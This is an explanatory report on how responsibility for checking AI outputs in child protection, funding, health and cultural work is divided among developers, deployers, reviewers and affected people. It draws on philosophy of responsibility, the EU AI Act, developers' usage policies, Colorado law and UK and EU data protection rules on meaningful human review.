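# Who is responsible for checking AI outputs that affect families, funding, health and culture

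## The people involved and what responsibility means

Councils, hospitals, insurers, funders and museums now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft records, score applications, suggest treatments and translate texts, usually on condition that a person checks the result. An *output* is anything these systems produce that others rely on, such as a score or a summary. A *human in the loop* is an arrangement in which a person must approve an output before it takes effect.

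That condition only partly settles who is responsible, because the person who checks is one of four parties and "responsible" has several meanings. The *developer* builds the system. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its work. The *reviewer* is the person who receives the output and has the job of checking it. The *affected person* is the parent, patient, claimant or community whose interests the output affects.

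### A false sentence in a case note

Suppose a council buys a tool that records home visits and drafts the case note. A social worker visits a mother and her young son. The mother says she used to leave the boy with a neighbour when she was drinking, but has not had a drink for fourteen months. The draft reads: "Mother leaves child with neighbour when drinking." The social worker, who has made five visits that day, reads the draft in the evening, finds it fluent and mostly right, and approves it. A month later, a manager who has never met the family reads the sentence and calls a formal child protection meeting.

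The developer had the earliest chance to prevent this. It could have tested the tool on realistic home visits, with a television on and a child interrupting, and measured how often it lost a tense or a "not". It could also have linked every sentence of the draft to the matching moment in the recording, so that checking a doubtful line took seconds. Nobody at the company saw this sentence, so the developer could not have caught it.

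The council bought the tool and decided what to use it for. It could have compared a few hundred drafts with their recordings before letting any into the files, set aside time in the working day for reading drafts, and shown families their notes. The social worker was the only employee who had heard the mother speak, and he could have corrected the tense in a moment. The manager could have rung him. The mother knew the facts best and would have spotted the mistake at once, but nobody showed her the note and she had no control over the record.

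*Automation bias* made it harder for the social worker to read carefully, which most people who hear this story will probably say he should have done. The term means the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Here, that evidence was his own memory. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) concludes that a human in the loop is no longer a useful safeguard once they treat the machine's suggestion as effectively unchallengeable.

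### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a ship's captain to distinguish the meanings of "responsibility". As Rubel, Castro and Pham retell it in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, the captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship, a court convicts him of criminal negligence, and his employer has to pay for the loss of life and property.

Four of those meanings matter for AI outputs. A party may have caused the harm, meaning its action is a key part of the explanation. It may have had a duty to prevent the harm, usually because of its role. It may have to answer for the harm by giving its reasons to people entitled to ask for them, and it may have to pay for the harm.

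In the case note, these fall on different parties. The tool produced the false sentence, but nobody can sensibly demand reasons from it. Rubel and colleagues similarly argue that passengers may be impressed by an autopilot that steers their ship to safety, but that admiration and respect for it would be out of place. The social worker put the sentence in the file by approving it. He and the council had a duty to keep an accurate record, and the council and the developer had a duty to test the tool. If the mother complains, a head of service who never saw the note may owe her an explanation of why the council let software draft records. The council or its insurer will probably pay any compensation, though that depends on the law and the contracts.

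Having to pay does not imply having done wrong. The captain's employer may have been sober and careful throughout.

### Control and knowledge

Blame classically requires control and knowledge as well as causation. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) writes that the agent must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) treats the lack of knowledge or control as an excuse that people offer, either ignorance or compulsion, and focuses mostly on when these excuses fail.

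The hurried social worker can partly plead each excuse. He heard the mother state the fact that mattered, but by evening, after seeing several other families, he may have forgotten it. He may also not have known that the tool drops tenses, if neither the developer nor the council told him. Thompson does not excuse deliberate or negligent ignorance, so a reviewer who approved the draft without reading it could not plead ignorance. It is harder to judge one who read it and missed a tense. If the council had deleted the recording and given the review to an office manager who was not on the visit, the manager could have checked little beyond the spelling and would not have met the knowledge condition at all.

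The social worker had some control, because he could edit the drafts. According to Thompson, officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their range of options, which limits their responsibility but does not remove it. The council had left the social worker to either approve drafts quickly or fall behind on visits, but he could still have told his manager that he was unable to check the drafts properly. Thompson judges junior officials by what an average official could have accomplished in the circumstances, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Restoring Responsibility*, a book of his essays. If most social workers with that caseload would have missed the error in tense, this one's failure to notice it is better evidence that the caseload was too heavy than that he was careless.

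People seem to sense when their control has gone. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or only one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the last round every action led to a crash. Participants with a single selectable action felt less responsible for it than the others did, while the groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were much the same in every group, so what the overseers shed did not pass to the developer. (The questionnaire left out the deployer, which is a pity for present purposes.)

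The participants were novices with a simulated drone, and feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. The experiment is still relevant to the approve button. Participants could always reject every action on offer, but they did so in less than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice. A reviewer who must either approve a note or rewrite all of it at night has little more choice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement.

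### Many hands

An engineer picked the test recordings, a procurement officer accepted the results, a team leader drew up the rota and a social worker clicked "approve". None of these acts looks nearly as bad as what happened to the family. When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980) named this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

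Thompson argues that blaming only the organisation does not solve the problem, because then all its members are equally guilty or all are excused, whatever each of them did. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because if it works for one person it works for everyone involved, and nobody is responsible. But he concedes that even when individual blame is shared out carefully, it can add up to less than the harm.

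Thompson would shift attention from the outcome to the design of the organisation, where someone had the knowledge and power to change the flawed process and did not. The organisation then names people to oversee the process, and they answer for it if the same kind of failure happens again. These people need both independence and inside knowledge, which Thompson admits are hard to combine. For the council, this might mean an officer outside the team that bought the tool, who regularly compares drafts with recordings. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, similarly ask for identifiable people with the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes or suspend use. They do not consider an approval step alone to be responsible oversight.

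### The responsibility gap and the decision to deploy

Matthias thought that learning machines raised a deeper difficulty than a crowd of contributors. He argued that an operating manual ordinarily transfers control of a device from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the device will behave. An operator who uses it accordingly accepts the consequences. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns the house down, but its maker is responsible if it explodes. Nobody can write such a manual for a neural network, because its makers can find out what it has learned only by testing it. The problem grows when the machine keeps learning in use, because neither the maker nor the operator can then predict its behaviour or control it enough to be blamed fairly, which creates a *responsibility gap*. The argument is somewhat weaker for a note-taking tool, which need not keep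 learning during visits, but its makers still cannot predict which sentences it will get wrong.

Matthias also saw that adding a human check doesn't easily solve the problem. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to verify every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, because a place with enough experts wouldn't need it. The council has a milder version of this problem. If it bought the tool to save the social worker's time, a check thorough enough to catch every lost tense would use up much of the time saved.

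The usual reply is that the gap, if it exists, covers the machine's behaviour but not the decision to use it. Matthias partly agrees, allowing in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, goes further. It argues that a corporate deployer typically has decisive control over goals, guardrails, monitoring and escalation, so it is not clear that any gap arises.

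The disagreement is about what kind of foresight responsibility requires. Matthias sets statistical knowledge aside because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a given lift will. That is fair to the social worker, who sees one plausible draft at a time, but too generous to the council, which makes a decision about thousands of drafts, for which the error rate is the relevant fact. Thompson's standard for executives fits here, since it requires them to have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, not to have foreseen the specific mistake. If, say, one draft in fifty contains a false statement, and the council knew this or could have found out, then it chose to put those statements into family records, except those its reviewers catch.

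The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is an abundance of responsibility, not the gap Matthias found. He holds that anyone who causally contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against it must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver may owe the parents only an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, but he would wrong them further if he shrugged and walked away. By this test the developer, the council and the social worker each owe the mother an answer, and one party's answer does not reduce what the others owe. The argument is persuasive about who must answer, but it does not try to establish who is to blame. In practice, each of the three can refer her to the next, and Kiener himself says the real difficulty is handling the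 abundance.

### Where the blame goes

Public blame tends to fall on the person closest to a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Her cases come from heavy machinery. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor, and the headlines cited human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank. They were misled because that tank stayed full. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at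 fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators then reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off.

Blame does not always go this way. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not detect the malfunction except through patients' reports of pain, and that months of inquiry came before the publicity. The social worker is more exposed to blame than the technicians were. He was in the room, his name is on the note, and anyone who compares the note with the recording will find an error he could have caught.

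Unlike a crumple zone, which can form without anyone intending it, *agency laundering* is something an organisation does. As Rubel and colleagues define it, a party responsible for some matter brings in another process, person or entity and credits it with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures the party's own part in the result, so the party fails to account for it properly. One of their examples is the Houston school district, which used a company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test scores and removed between 20% and 25% of those rated ineffective in the first three years. The district would not correct an individual teacher's score, because redoing the analysis would cost money and might change other teachers' scores.

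The definition covers laundering through a person as well as through software. A council that answers the mother's complaint with "a qualified social worker approved the note" states a fact but also draws attention away from the purchase, the testing and the caseload. Rubel and colleagues point out that claiming a responsibility gap can do the same. Delegation can also be honest. They cite a Wisconsin ruling that let judges consider a computed risk score only alongside independent factors, so judges still had their own reasons to give.

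### Why families, funding, health and culture

This vocabulary would also fit a tool that sorts warehouse orders, but it matters more in these four fields because the errors are hard to reverse. A child protection inquiry can leave a trace in the file even if it finds nothing. A community group may close before its appeal over a lost grant succeeds. A patient cannot get back the months lost to a delayed treatment, and a wrong description of a sacred object passes from one catalogue to the next.

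The people affected often cannot see the error either. Tech Policy Press observes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that flagged welfare recipients can rarely see the score that counted against them, let alone the data behind it, so the burden of proof falls on the party with the least information.

Many of the errors are also partly matters of judgement. The lost tense was a mistake of fact that a recording can settle. If the draft had added that the mother "seemed evasive", a recording could not settle whether that was right. Two experienced social workers might disagree about it, and a reviewer who reads that description before forming his own view may well end up agreeing with it.

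## How laws and contracts divide the duties

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out in detail who must do what when a person oversees an AI system. Its main duties apply to *high-risk systems*, those in categories that need special safeguards, including human oversight. The Act divides these duties between the deployer and the developer, which it calls the provider. It does not normally bind a British council, so we will assume for now that the council with the note-taking tool is in an EU country.

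The Act puts no duty on the reviewer. The social worker comes into it only as someone whom the developer and the council must equip, although his employer and his profession may hold him to standards of their own. (A self-employed therapist who buys her own tool is deployer and reviewer at once.)

### What the developer must build and explain

Article 13 requires the developer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the measures for human oversight, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. If the note-taking tool were high-risk, a line such as "accuracy may vary" would be far from enough. The council would need something more like a figure for how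 often the tool gets a verb's tense wrong in a noisy room.

Article 14 is about design. The developer must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, either through features of the product or by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 14(4), the reviewer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
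- remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

Parts of this list suit a machine better than a document. A stop button, for example, does little about a false sentence in a file. The power to override matters more, but reviewers can correct an error only if they notice it. The Act requires the developer to state how accurate the system is, but no article expressly requires anyone to measure the *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. A developer might try to satisfy the item on automation bias with an on-screen warning.

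### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register.

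The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the developer and the regulator without undue delay, and suspend use. This duty is hard to meet if reviewers fix bad outputs without reporting them, because nobody sees the pattern. To meet it, a council would have to count the corrections its social workers make.

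An overloaded reviewer would have to rely mainly on the word "support" in Article 26. The word can naturally be read to include time, but the article gives no figure for how many outputs one person can check in a day. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the developer has indicated. If the instructions call only for a professional to read each draft, a council could argue that reading drafts in the evening is enough. A regulator might well disagree, but the text does not settle the question.

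Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do this for almost all the uses in Annex III. So must any deployer that uses AI to score people's credit or to price their life or health insurance. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, how the system might harm them, how human oversight will work, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

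An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment for this and provides for a template questionnaire. These changes should save small public bodies a good deal of work, but they may also make it easier to complete the form without asking reviewers whether they have time.

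### Which uses count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Families, health and culture have no heading of their own, so most uses in the four fields have to fit under point 5, on essential services.

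| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing claims for an essential public benefit | Yes | Point 5(a) |
| Deciding who is eligible for a public healthcare service | Yes | Point 5(a) |
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | Yes | Point 5(d) |
| Diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device | Yes | Product safety law (Annex I) |
| Pricing an individual's life or health insurance | Yes | Point 5(c) |
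| Advising a private health insurer to refuse a claim | Probably not | Point 5(c) covers only risk assessment and pricing |
| Scoring the risk to a child for social workers | Unclear | Annex III does not name child protection |
| Drafting notes of home visits | Probably not | The tool does not assess eligibility |
| Ranking arts organisations' grant applications | No | Point 5(a) concerns individuals |
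| Translating or describing museum objects | No | Annex III has no matching use |

Child protection is the hardest of these to place. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. That easily includes a tool that decides which families qualify for home help, but a tool that scores reports of suspected abuse fits badly, because a family under investigation has not applied for anything. Protection is arguably a service to the child, and the Act's recitals mention social services, but their examples are situations such as maternity, illness and old age. If the police used the same score to assess whether a child was likely to become a victim of crime, point 6 would cover it, so the safeguards would, strangely, depend on which authority used the score.

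The insurance rule has a similar gap. A private insurer's system is high-risk if it raises a patient's premium, but probably not if it recommends refusing to pay for her operation, though the refusal may well matter more to her. If the insurer were acting for a public authority, point 5(a), which includes healthcare services, would probably apply.

Cultural funding mostly does not count as essential public assistance. A bursary for an individual artist does go to a person, but it would be hard to describe as essential.

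Article 6(3) exempts even a use listed in Annex III if the system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The developer decides whether its own product qualifies, but under the amended Act it must still document its reasoning before sale and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The exemption for preparatory tasks is broad, though, because a caseworker who reads a summary of a benefit claim instead of the claim itself may depend on that summary as heavily as on any score.

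### When a deployer becomes the provider

A council can take on the developer's duties without building an AI system. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. A contract can allocate the duties differently when the deployer has only added its name or trademark.

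Changing the purpose is probably the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a benefits office buys a general-purpose chatbot for writing letters, and a manager then sets it up to rank claims for housing assistance. Because the office has given the chatbot a purpose listed in Annex III, it would have to carry out the technical documentation, risk management and conformity assessment that the Act requires of a developer, and few benefits offices could do this.

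The original developer is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help. The European Union specified in 2026 that the developer must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Fines for breaking this rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

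The developer does not have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". One sentence in the terms of sale can therefore leave the benefits office with all of the duties but without the documents. Ignoring that sentence would be the office's own fault, but the people claiming housing assistance never saw it.

### The dates, and what applies until then

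Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for the stand-alone uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements. That could reduce the duties of a diagnostic tool's developer under Articles 13 and 14, but it would not change the hospital's duties under Article 26.

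Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the stand-alone duties will apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. According to the amending regulation's recitals, if one unit was lawfully sold before the deadline, later units of the same model are also exempt, provided that the design stays the same. An insurer could therefore buy a health-pricing tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the developer first sold it in November 2027 and never changed its design. Software seldom goes unchanged for that long, so the exemption may not last. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

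Despite the delay, the bans on certain AI practices and the duties for general-purpose models still apply, and the transparency duties generally began in August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). Data protection law also still restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. The 2026 amendments weakened deployers' duty to train their staff. Deployers must now take measures to support "AI literacy", roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

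### What the developers' policies require

Until December 2027, the clearest requirement that a person check AI outputs may be in a contract. Companies that sell general-purpose models set usage policies, and customers who break them can lose access. The three largest American developers all require human involvement in high-stakes uses, but they describe it very differently.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers decisions, submissions and "other steps" that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, in areas that include medicine, insurance and essential government services. Customers may not offer others tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The policy does not define human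 review or set any qualification for reviewers outside the licensed professions.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions that have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision". Its examples include healthcare, insurance and social welfare. Supervision is arguably weaker than review, since a manager can supervise a process by watching a dashboard without reading any single decision. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers its health models, also prohibits automated decisions in these fields, but classes them as a kind of misleading content.

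Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets the strictest requirements for the reviewer. A qualified person with authority to change a high-risk recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. The affected person must be told that AI was used, but need not be told which model. Anthropic's earlier *Usage Policy Update* applied such requirements only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The current version also covers recommendations that an organisation uses to make its own decisions about people.

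As an exception to its rule, Anthropic does not require human review before a customer pays an insurance claim, approves care that a clinician has ordered or grants a public benefit, as long as the decision is wholly favourable. This sensibly leaves reviewers more time for refusals, but some favourable mistakes hurt people later. For example, a family that receives a benefit in error may have spent the money by the time the authority reclaims it.

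Anthropic also excludes internal drafting and summarising that is not itself the final recommendation. The social worker's case note probably falls under that exclusion. Under OpenAI's broader wording, adding a damaging sentence to a child's file might well count as a step that materially affects the family's rights, so the council would need human review. The social worker provided that review by reading and approving the draft, and the policy sets no standard for how carefully a reviewer must read.

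### Passing on a duty without the information

Anthropic's policy also makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy and suitability of the advice or decision. This is nearly the reverse of the AI Act, which gives duties to the organisations and none to the reviewer. The policy also binds end users of other companies' products that use Anthropic's models, so a social worker could be subject to it without knowing which company's model the council's tool uses.

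Whether this is fair depends on what the reviewer needs to know to check the output. The social worker can check that a draft matches the visit, because he was there. A benefits officer who receives a score without the factors behind it cannot check it this way. She can assess the claim afresh, if she has the file and the time, or she can agree with the score. Neither of them can tell from a single case that the tool makes mistakes with, say, regional accents, so someone has to test for that and tell them.

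A developer could fairly argue that it cannot test all of its model's thousands of uses, and that the customer chose the use, knows the setting and can run a trial before relying on the output. This argument is strong when the customer is a large insurer, much weaker when it is a small arts charity, and weaker still when it is one employee. Often a third company has built the product on top of the model. That company is usually best placed to do the testing, because it can see both how the tool works and what its customers do with it.

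OpenAI commits to publishing what its systems can and cannot do, but neither its usage policy nor Anthropic's promises customers an error rate for their own task, and the developer may not know it. A contract can settle which company bears a loss, but the error rate stays unknown until someone measures it. A developer can reasonably leave customers to check individual outputs, but it should not be able to transfer responsibility for failures it knew about and did not disclose. A customer that cannot find out how often a tool fails has a good reason not to use it for decisions about people.

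The AI Act will partly address this. From December 2027, Article 25(4) will require the developer of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. A developer of general-purpose models might try to avoid helping customers who repurpose its product by arguing that its usage policy clearly excludes high-risk uses. That argument would be awkward for a company whose policy allows benefit decisions with human review, because that policy permits a high-risk use.

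### Colorado's alternative

Colorado ties a developer's legal protection more directly to the information it provides. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

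The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person, including in health care, insurance and public benefits. The developer must tell deployers the technology's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, and give them instructions for human review. A developer that withholds information a deployer needs for the deployer's own disclosures must say so.

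The deployer must tell people that it uses such technology. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to explain the technology's role, and the person can then ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law therefore requires human review only after a decision and on request, whereas the EU requires oversight while the system is in use. Having to ask is a burden on people who are ill or short of money, and some of them will not do it. However, those who do ask may bring facts that the original reviewer never had.

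The bill's definition of meaningful human review is stricter in some ways than Article 14. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". A reviewer who read only the AI's summary when the original documents were available would fail this test.

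In discrimination cases, courts must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer, and a contract cannot make one of them cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts. Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of this ban. A developer can still rely on a customer's promise to cover its liability if the customer used the system in a way the developer never intended or marketed, but only if the developer supplied the documentation that the law requires. These rules apply only to discrimination.

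Most of the law does not apply to hospitals and health insurers covered by the federal health privacy law, or to medical devices under federal oversight. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. People can have false facts about themselves corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores, so a claimant could challenge "leaves child with neighbour when drinking" but perhaps not "seemed evasive".

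Colorado's law also excludes tools used solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review of administrative processing. The council's tool would probably fall outside the law for that reason, much as it falls outside Annex III and Anthropic's requirements. All of them treat a draft as less dangerous than a decision because a person will read it first, which is reasonable only if the reader usually notices errors.

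## When a human check counts as a human decision

Data protection law distinguishes between a benefits officer who adds up a claimant's income on a calculator and decides the claim herself, and a program that refuses the claim and posts the letter overnight without the officer's involvement. It does so because, when the program decides, nobody has considered whether the claimant's circumstances are unusual, and nobody can give the claimant reasons beyond the program's own.

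The law has to distinguish the calculator from the overnight program. If special rights covered every decision that involved a computer, they would cover nearly every decision. But any organisation could avoid those rights by having someone press a key if they lapsed whenever an employee handled the file. Most AI outputs in this field fall somewhere between the calculator and the overnight program.

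### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under one of the GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, such decisions should not concern a child.

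The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what information it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

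The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the loan applicant could not have got an explanation of her score. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how the score worked. The Court also held that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

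A company that scores people can therefore owe them an explanation even when someone else sends the refusal. This probably does not apply to a developer that only sells a council software to run on the council's own files. In that case, the council would have to answer for the score. The judgment also does not specify how closely a decision must follow the score to rely on it "strongly". It covers a bank that follows the score almost every time, but might not cover one that departs from it in a fifth of cases.

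A company that builds its own system must also provide meaningful human involvement. Hennis (2026) points out in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber owed this to its drivers even though it was both developer and deployer. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Uber's €825 million fine to Article 22.

None of this would help the mother whose case note got a tense wrong. A false sentence is not a decision, and the manager who called the meeting could have chosen not to. Article 22 is unlikely to apply unless managers call a meeting almost every time a draft mentions drinking. The mother would do better to rely on the GDPR's separate requirement that organisations keep personal data accurate.

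### The UK rule since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful". It only requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through *profiling*, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as health, reliability or finances.

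The larger change is in what the law allows. An organisation may now generally let software take significant decisions about people if it provides the four safeguards in Article 22C. It must:

- give people information about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington.

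Article 22B still prohibits software from making significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity, religion or sex life, with two exceptions. The first is when the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision. The second is when there is a substantial public interest and the decision either is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. Much of the work in this report's four fields involves sensitive data. A disability benefit claim, for example, can hardly be assessed without health information.

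Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether certain kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. The minister could require proof of careful review, or declare that a quick approval is enough.

The same *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would pass this test even if the officer who could have intervened never looked at it. The rules for everybody else include the word "meaningful", so Parliament presumably wanted more than an opportunity to intervene in those cases.

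### What the UK regulator expects of a reviewer

The fullest account of "meaningful" is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March on automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
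- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

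In one of the ICO's examples, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late. If an HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, a person has made the decision. A decision is automated if, for example, a system profiles a benefit claimant and sets her entitlement without human involvement.

The training requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because it depends on what the developer and the deployer have learned about the system and passed on. Both may be unable to explain a neural network's "logic", so a sensible regulator would probably accept a working knowledge of when the system fails.

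The draft sets no minimum time per case and no expected rate of disagreement. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, addresses the practical problem more directly. It recommends that organisations give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time, log each override and the reasons for it, and make reviewers independent enough to influence senior decisions.

The guidance was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the previous version stays available until the regulator finalises the new one (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator was also collecting evidence until 20 November for a statutory code on the subject (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until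 November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). Organisations have therefore applied the new law for most of a year without final guidance on what its central term means.

### California and the European Commission

California's privacy rules use a similar definition. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), for human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

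The phrase "any other relevant information" makes California's test stricter than the British draft in one respect. A reviewer might satisfy the ICO by checking the data the system used, but in California they would also have to read, for example, a relevant letter that the system never processed.

California's rules are much narrower, though. They apply to businesses, and the significant decisions PYMNTS lists concern finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare, not public benefits or arts grants.

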